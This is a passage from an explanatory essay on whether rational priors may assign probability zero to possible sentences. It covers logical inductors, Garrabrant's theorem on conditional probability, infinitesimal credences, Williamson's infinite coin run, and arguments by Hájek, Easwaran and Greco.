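This affects the priors that Hutter and colleagues recommend, since the Gaifman condition makes a reasoner who accepts the Peano axioms certain of every true sentence of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's result as showing that these priors have no computable approximation.

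Logical inductors assign a limiting probability below 1 to every true Π₁ sentence that Γ does not prove. For example, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that the Peano axioms are consistent. Hutter and colleagues' reasoner would be certain of this, but no computer can approximate its beliefs.

### Conditioning on infinite theories

Uniform non-dogmatism covers only theories whose axioms a program can list. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, proves that no reasoner can extend it to all theories, even with unlimited computing power. The proof concerns a conditional probability P(s | T), defined for every sentence s and every consistent theory T, that meets three conditions:

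- P(· | T) obeys the probability axioms and gives 1 to everything T proves.
- P(s ∧ r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T ∪ {r}).
- If s implies every sentence in T, then adding T to what the reasoner already accepts never lowers the probability of s.

The theorem is that, for some theory T, a sentence that T doesn't prove has probability 1. The negation of that sentence then has probability zero, even though it is consistent with T.

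The proof builds up evidence against a sentence s without ever refuting it. Suppose s starts with probability 1/2, and each raven is black with probability 1/2, independently of s and of the other ravens. The reasoner first learns "if s, then raven 1 is black". This eliminates half of the probability of s and none of the probability of ¬s, so s falls to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. Learning "if s, then raven 2 is black" lowers it to 1/5, and further sentences lower it to 1/9, 1/17 and so on. After 20 such sentences, the probability of s is about one in a million.

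For an arbitrary P, the colours may not be independent of s, so Garrabrant uses P to choose each new sentence. At every step, take a sentence r that s and the theory so far leave open. If P considers s ∧ r no more likely than s ∧ ¬r, add "if s, then r". Otherwise, add "if s, then not r". Either way, this at least halves the odds of s. Let T∞ be the theory that contains all the added sentences. Since ¬s implies each of them, the third condition makes ¬s at least as probable given T∞ as it was at any finite stage. The probability of s given T∞ is therefore zero. But T∞ doesn't refute s, because every finite part of it is consistent with s.

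Garrabrant asked whether the theorem still holds without the third condition. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner derived that condition from the other two for finite theories, but Garrabrant replied that the proof needs it for the infinite theory T∞.

Another commenter, János Kramár, objected that a good conditional probability doesn't have to handle every theory, including those that no program can list. Uniform non-dogmatism supports this objection. If a program can list T, and T is consistent with both s and ¬s, a logical inductor's limiting probability gives positive values to T together with s and to T together with ¬s. The probability of s given T is then strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant's construction must therefore produce a theory that no program can list when it is applied to a logical inductor's limit. No computable source of evidence could present all of that theory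 to the reasoner.

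## Whether every zero is a mistake

A computable reasoner with a rich enough language has to give probability zero to some satisfiable sentences. Many philosophers would still count each zero as a fault, because they accept regularity, the principle that whatever is possible should have positive probability. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek rejects the principle but names Carnap, Shimony, Kemeny, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms among its defenders. The dispute is mostly about propositions, understood as sets of possibilities, and only some of its arguments apply to sentences.

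The principle depends on what "possible" means. If it means logically possible, then "Clinton is the number 17" must have positive probability, which Hájek thinks absurd. If it means metaphysically possible, then "no thinking thing exists" must have positive probability too, although any reasoner can be certain that it is false. Hájek therefore concentrates on "live" possibilities, those the reasoner has not ruled out with certainty, and argues that regularity fails even for them. Tang considers a version that covers only what is compatible with the reasoner's beliefs, and finds it too lenient because it would allow anyone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE to be certain of it.

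Strong non-dogmatism is closest to the logical version, but a reasoner can still rule out "Clinton is the number 17" by accepting an axiom such as "no person is a number".

### The counting argument

Only countably many mutually exclusive possibilities can have positive probability, as we mentioned in the second section. At most n of them can have probability 1/n or more, since n + 1 of them would have a total probability greater than 1. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list all the possibilities with positive probability by writing down those with probability 1 (at most one), then those with at least 1/2 (at most two), and so on.

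A real-valued probability can give positive values to only countably many infinite sequences of coin tosses. No list contains all the sequences, because a sequence that differs from the k-th one at toss k, for every k, is not on the list. So some sequences must get zero, although any of them could occur. This holds whether or not the coin is fair. If it is fair and the tosses are independent, every sequence gets zero, because its first n tosses have probability 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

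A countable alphabet has only countably many sentences, so the counting argument doesn't rule out strong non-dogmatism. It can still apply to complete descriptions, where a complete description of a world is the set of all sentences true in it. Some languages have only countably many complete descriptions. In the alphabet with one constant a and one predicate p, a complete description is determined by how many objects are p, how many are not, and whether a is p. Each count is a finite number or "infinitely many", so a prior can give every complete description a positive probability. The raven language has uncountably many complete descriptions, at least one for each infinite sequence of colours, so even a strongly non-dogmatic prior must give most of them zero.

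### A raven sequence that gets zero

The list construction for strongly non-dogmatic priors gives weight 1/(i(i+1)) to a chosen interpretation Iᵢ for each i. To find a sequence of colours that gets zero, give raven i the opposite of its colour in Iᵢ. With the four models from the earlier example, the sequence starts like this:

| i | Chosen model Iᵢ | Raven i in Iᵢ | Raven i in the new sequence | Probability of the sequence so far |
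|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ravens black | black | not black | at most 1/2 |
| 2 | only raven 1 not black | black | not black | at most 1/3 |
| 3 | all ravens black | black | not black | at most 1/4 |
| 4 | only raven 7 not black | black | not black | at most 1/5 |

The first n colours conflict with each of I₁, …, Iₙ, which have a total weight of 1 − 1/(n+1), so the joint probability of those colours is at most 1/(n+1). This probability is positive for every n, because any finite pattern of colours is satisfiable, but it tends to zero as n grows.

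No satisfiable sentence implies all the colours in this sequence. Such a sentence would have positive probability, but that probability would have to be at most 1/(n+1) for every n, which is impossible. So the reasoner has given probability zero to a sequence that no sentence of the language can single out.

This zero still makes the reasoner's forecasts worse. Since the joint probability of the colours tends to zero, the amounts by which the forecasts for them fall short of 1 add up to infinity, as with Laplace's prior and the all-black law. If the prior gave this world positive weight, Hutter's bound would keep that sum finite. But every prior has this problem in most worlds, so it is no reason to prefer another prior.

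### Infinitesimal probabilities

The counting argument relies on the assumption that every positive number is at least 1/n for some positive integer n. In 1980 Lewis and Skyrms suggested dropping this assumption and allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) explains how the logician Abraham Robinson proved that a suitable number system exists. The proof starts with all the first-order sentences true of the real numbers, in a language with a name for each real number. It then adds a new constant c, the sentence c > 0, and the sentence c < r for every positive real r. Any finite part of this collection has a model, because c can be a small enough real number. By compactness, the whole collection has a model, and in that model c is infinitesimal. Mathematicians call the numbers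 in such models hyperreals.

In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) build a theory of probability meant to give every set of outcomes a probability and to make every possible event more probable than an impossible one.

However, a reasoner needs a positive real prior to learn a law from its instances, and an infinitesimal one hardly helps. If A has infinitesimal probability and the evidence B has a positive real one, then P(A | B) is at most P(A)/P(B), which is infinitesimal. Suppose a reasoner gives "all ravens are black" an infinitesimal prior ε and the rest to the fair-coin hypothesis. After n black ravens, the law has a probability of about 2ⁿε, which is below one in a million for every finite n. Easwaran uses this against Lewis and Skyrms, who had complained that someone who starts a proposition at zero stubbornly refuses to believe it whatever the evidence.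 Someone who starts it at an infinitesimal, as they propose, will refuse to believe it too.

### Williamson's infinite run of heads

"Every toss lands heads" is a single sentence, so arguments about its probability apply directly to probabilities on sentences. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that if the coin is fair, even infinitesimals cannot keep this sentence above zero. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, starting at second 1, and someone else does the same with another fair coin, starting at second 2. Let A be "the first coin always lands heads", A′ "the first coin lands heads from second 2 on", and B "the second coin always lands heads". Williamson's argument has three premises:

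1. P(A) = P(B), because both are complete runs of a fair coin, and it shouldn't matter when a run starts.
2. P(B) = P(A′), because both are runs of a fair coin over exactly the same seconds.
3. P(A) = ½P(A′), because A requires one extra head, which is independent of the rest.

Together these give P(A) = ½P(A), so P(A) = 0. The calculation is just as valid for hyperreals.

Defenders of infinitesimals mostly reject the first premise or the second. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that regularity survives and that a basic property of shifts in a series of independent tosses has to be given up. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) treats the effect of shifts as a rule for calculating: starting one toss later doubles the probability of all heads, doubling the rate of tossing squares it, and the probability of heads on every odd-numbered toss is the square root of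 the probability of all heads.

Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, object that Williamson has assumed a particular mathematical model. One can also model a vast number of tosses by an infinite hyperreal whole number H. Leaving out one toss then gives H − 1 tosses, and we should not expect the two runs to have the same probability. This is a good reply if the example is about "a vast number of tosses" in general, but it is less convincing if the language has a numeral for each toss and the domain contains only tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on, because dropping the first toss then leaves a sequence of the same form.

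Symmetry also causes trouble outside coin tossing. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* argues that regular probabilities cannot stay the same under all rigid motions, even for simple, countable sets of outcomes. If so, physical laws that are the same everywhere could not determine these probabilities. Bottazzi and Katz answer that physics does not require symmetry under every real-numbered rotation, and they describe regular hyperreal models of a spinner that are symmetric under rotations by rational angles.

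### Known chances

With real-valued probabilities, the run of heads creates a conflict even without Williamson's premises. Let F be the sentence "the coin is fair and its tosses are independent". Under Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly, a reasoner who knows the chance of an event should have a degree of belief in it equal to that chance. Given F, the reasoner should therefore assign probability 2⁻ⁿ to the first n tosses all landing heads, for every n, so "every toss lands heads" must get zero given F. But "F, and every toss lands heads" is satisfiable, since logic alone doesn't limit what a fair coin can do. Strong non-dogmatism requires this sentence to have positive probability, so a reasoner with real-valued probabilities cannot satisfy both principles.

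Suppose the reasoner follows strong non-dogmatism and gives "every toss lands heads" a probability of one in a million given F, distributing the rest as for a fair coin. After 20 heads, the probability given F that the coin will land heads forever is about one half. After 40 heads, it is about 0.999999. So a reasoner who was certain that the coin was fair would, after 40 heads, be almost certain that it would never land tails.

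In this case the zero seems more reasonable than the positive probability. It does little harm as long as F is not certain, because "every toss lands heads" can still get positive probability from the case where F is false. After a long run of heads, the reasoner will conclude that the coin isn't fair. If the coin is fair and lands heads forever by chance, that conclusion is wrong, but no one could tell from the tosses.

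### Easwaran's case against hyperreal credences

Easwaran also finds that no hyperreal number seems to fit as the probability of the infinite run of heads. Suppose the tosses continue past all the ordinary numbers to some infinite hyperreal whole number N. Heads on every toss up to N has probability 2⁻ᴺ, and it implies heads on all the ordinary tosses, so the ordinary run should be at least as probable as 2⁻ᴺ. For any infinitesimal, one can choose N so that 2⁻ᴺ is larger, so the run's probability must exceed every infinitesimal. It must also be smaller than every positive real number, and no hyperreal number meets both conditions. Easwaran thinks the problem arises because one cannot refer to the set of ordinary whole numbers within a hyperreal model, and so cannot use the model to calculate the probability of an event defined by that set.

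Perhaps hyperreal credences don't come from a calculation. Easwaran's main argument is meant to exclude them anyway:

1. The physical facts determine a person's credences, so some function leads from a description of the world to each credence.
2. That function is not so complex that standard set theory without the axiom of choice leaves its existence undecided.
3. Real numbers can describe all physical quantities.
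4. Set theory without the axiom of choice leaves it undecided whether any function from real numbers has infinitesimal values.

It follows that nobody has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary proposition. The last premise rests on a theorem. One can use an infinitesimal to define a set of real numbers that cannot be assigned a length, not even zero. Given some assumptions about very large infinite sets, it is consistent without the axiom of choice that no such set exists.

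Bottazzi and Katz describe systems that allow infinitesimals without the axiom of choice. This answers the complaint that infinitesimals always depend on the axiom, but it doesn't clearly answer Easwaran, whose argument is about a fixed rule that leads from the physical facts to one infinitesimal rather than another. Someone could also deny that physics needs only real numbers. Easwaran replies that they should have a reason from physics for denying it, not just a wish to save regularity.

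None of this counts against strong non-dogmatism, because its values are real numbers and the list construction doesn't need the axiom of choice for a countable alphabet.

### Hájek's arguments

Hájek describes the history of regularity as an arms race. Critics imagined a dart thrown at the real numbers between 0 and 1. It has uncountably many possible landing points, and no real-valued probability can give all of them more than zero. Defenders switched to hyperreal values. Hájek then throws the dart at the *hyperreal* numbers between 0 and 1. If an interval's probability equals its width, each landing point must get probability zero, because it lies inside intervals of every infinitesimal width. Defenders can add still smaller values, but critics can then add more landing points. Alexander Pruss proved that the critics always win if the values are fixed in advance, because some possibility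 gets zero whenever there are more possibilities than values. His proof needs no assumption about symmetry.

The arms race never starts for sentences, since enlarging the world doesn't add any sentences to a countable language.

Hájek also objects that a reasoner may rationally have no probability at all for some live possibilities. One example is a set of landing points so irregular that it has no length. This case can't arise with sentences, because every sentence picks out a set of interpretations with a definite weight. Hájek's more controversial example is a reasoner's own free choice. Some philosophers think a reasoner can't assign a probability to a choice while making it, which could apply to a sentence such as "I will look at raven 7".

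In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek argues that regularity conflicts with decision theory. Greco (2025) summarises the problem in *Humility and Complexity*. We can coherently suppose that an action will start a gamble of infinite expected value. The standard example is the St Petersburg game, which pays £2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Its expected value is 2 × ½ + 4 × ¼ + 8 × ⅛ + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If "reading this page will start a St Petersburg game" has any positive real probability, then reading the page has infinite expected value, unless possible losses make it undefined. The same is true of every other action, so expected value can no longer rank actions.

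This objection applies to sentences, because a finite sentence can describe the game. But it assumes that utility has no upper limit. If no outcome is worth more than some fixed amount, every expected value is finite, and remote hypotheses influence decisions in proportion to their probability. Someone who insists on unlimited utility has to either give probability zero to a great many satisfiable sentences or find a different decision rule.

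### Probability zero and impossibility

In standard probability theory, an event can have probability zero and still be possible. An infinitely fine dart that hits a board at random could land on the centre line, but the probability that it does is zero because the line fits inside arbitrarily narrow strips.

Kolmogorov went further in his 1933 book on the foundations of probability, remarking that an event of probability zero might still turn up in a long series of trials, for example once in n trials. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, shows that this remark is inconsistent with countable additivity, which Kolmogorov introduces later in the book. Under countable additivity, the probability that the event ever occurs is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is zero. Vovk also proves that, without countable additivity, some assignment of probabilities gives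 the event probability zero in each trial but makes it certain to occur eventually. The proof relies on the axiom of choice or something similar, so nobody can write out such an assignment explicitly.

The ultrafilter example in the first section has the same structure. Each raven has probability zero of being non-black, yet "some raven is not black" has probability 1. A reasoner with that prior who checks the ravens in order is certain to observe something of probability zero, and will then have no posterior. The Gaifman condition rules out such priors.

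Easwaran uses the distinction to defend zeros. A reasoner's state of mind includes a set of possibilities as well as the numbers, so the dart's hitting the centre line can count as more likely than a contradiction even though both have probability zero. For instance, one can call p more likely than q if p has a higher probability, or if p is true in every possibility where q is true and in some others. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) gives a counterexample to this rule and to similar proposals by Bruno de Finetti and Hájek. These rules correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but give wrong results elsewhere. *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) proves that such a rule, together with real-valued credences and two further assumptions about conditional credences and infinite lotteries, leads to a contradiction.

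Someone can reject one such rule without treating every possibility of probability zero as impossible. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* defends a weaker principle, which compares degrees of confidence without assigning them numbers. It holds that nobody should be at least as confident in something impossible as in something possible.

However, this distinction makes no difference to learning. A reasoner who says "I don't rule it out, I only give it probability zero" may be describing their attitude correctly, but no evidence to which they give positive probability will ever lead them to believe it.

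### Zeros on hypotheses worth believing

Easwaran presents Lewis and Skyrms with a dilemma about stubbornness. If a reasoner can learn propositions of probability zero as evidence, and conditional probability is taken as primitive, then learning one such proposition can raise the probability of others above zero. If nobody can learn these propositions as evidence, then never believing them isn't stubborn.

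The second half of the dilemma is plausible for the dart, since nobody can measure a position with infinite precision, but much less plausible for a universal law. We can't observe infinitely many ravens, but we can observe some black ones, and we may want to believe on that basis that all ravens are black. Each observation that supports the law has positive probability, so conditioning on it leaves the law's probability at zero, even if we use primitive conditional probabilities.

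Continuous quantities can raise the same problem. Easwaran mentions the exponent in the law of electrostatic force, which determines how quickly the force weakens with distance. Suppose a physicist spreads belief evenly over all exponents from 1.9 to 2.1. That gives "the exponent is exactly 2" probability zero, and it stays at zero however closely measurements agree with it. A second physicist gives exactly 2 a probability of 0.01 and spreads the other 0.99 evenly over the same range. If an experiment narrows the exponent to an interval of width 0.002 around 2, the second physicist's probability for exactly 2 rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.50. If the interval shrinks to a width of 0.00002, the probability rises to about 0.99.

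Both physicists thought every exponent in the range was possible. Giving zero to exactly 2 is worse than giving zero to an arbitrary exponent, because a theory might predict exactly 2 and someone might want to test it. Most of the other exponents have no finite description in the language, so nobody could state the hypothesis that a particular one is correct. A prior can give positive probability to every exponent that has such a description, since there are only countably many.

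In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) takes a similar approach to scientific practice. He argues that infinite coin tosses and continuous spinners don't occur in scientific practice, and that real-valued probabilities can handle the cases that do if one chooses a probability that preserves "enough" regularity.

### Setting hypotheses aside

Greco argues that giving zero to remote hypotheses can be a sensible response to one's own limits. Thirty independent yes-or-no questions already produce more than a billion cases, and the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact probabilistic inference is intractable in general. Greco proposes that reasoners first choose a "small world", a simplified model of the problem, and then calculate probabilities within it.

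A poker player, for example, considers the 52 standard cards and not the possibility that an opponent holds the "earl of quills". Greco argues that the player's model gives this possibility zero probability rather than no probability at all, because the cases in a model must have a total probability of 1, which leaves zero for everything else as a group. Adding a catch-all for unforeseen cards wouldn't restore regularity, because the model would still give probability 1 to other claims that could be false. For instance, it might give probability 1 to a bet paying off against a weaker hand, although the opponent could refuse to pay.

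Greco also questions the zeros that come from evidence. Someone who becomes certain that raven 1 is black may have misjudged it in poor light. If open-mindedness requires a positive probability for every coherent hypothesis at the start, it seems to require one afterward for the hypothesis that they were mistaken.

Another possible defence of zeros is that probabilities must sum to 1, so giving some to remote hypotheses leaves less for serious ones. But this reduction can be small. Suppose a reasoner reserves 1% of the prior for a strongly non-dogmatic probability and gives 99% to the serious rivals. The odds among the rivals stay the same. If the observations follow the probabilities that the rivals jointly assign, Ville's inequality implies that the reserve has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever growing to half of the total probability. The reserve can do more damage to decisions, where one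 remote hypothesis with enormous stakes may outweigh everything else.

Limits on computation are therefore a better reason than scarcity for leaving hypotheses out. They apply to machines as well as people, because no computable prior for a rich language can avoid every unwanted zero, even with unlimited time.

Greco thinks open-mindedness means being willing to revise the small world. One possible rule lets a reasoner give a coherent hypothesis zero probability if some circumstance would lead them to reconsider it. Greco finds this promising but doesn't insist on it, because nobody yet understands how people choose their small worlds, and the best method might permanently exclude some hypotheses.

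In the poker game, a single strange card is enough to prompt a revision, because it contradicts the model. But a thousand black ravens don't contradict the fair-coin prior, which gives every sequence of a thousand colours the same probability. The run looks suspicious only to someone who compares the fair-coin prior with another hypothesis, such as "all ravens are black". A reasoner who leaves laws out of the model therefore has to check the model's forecasts against such rivals from time to time.
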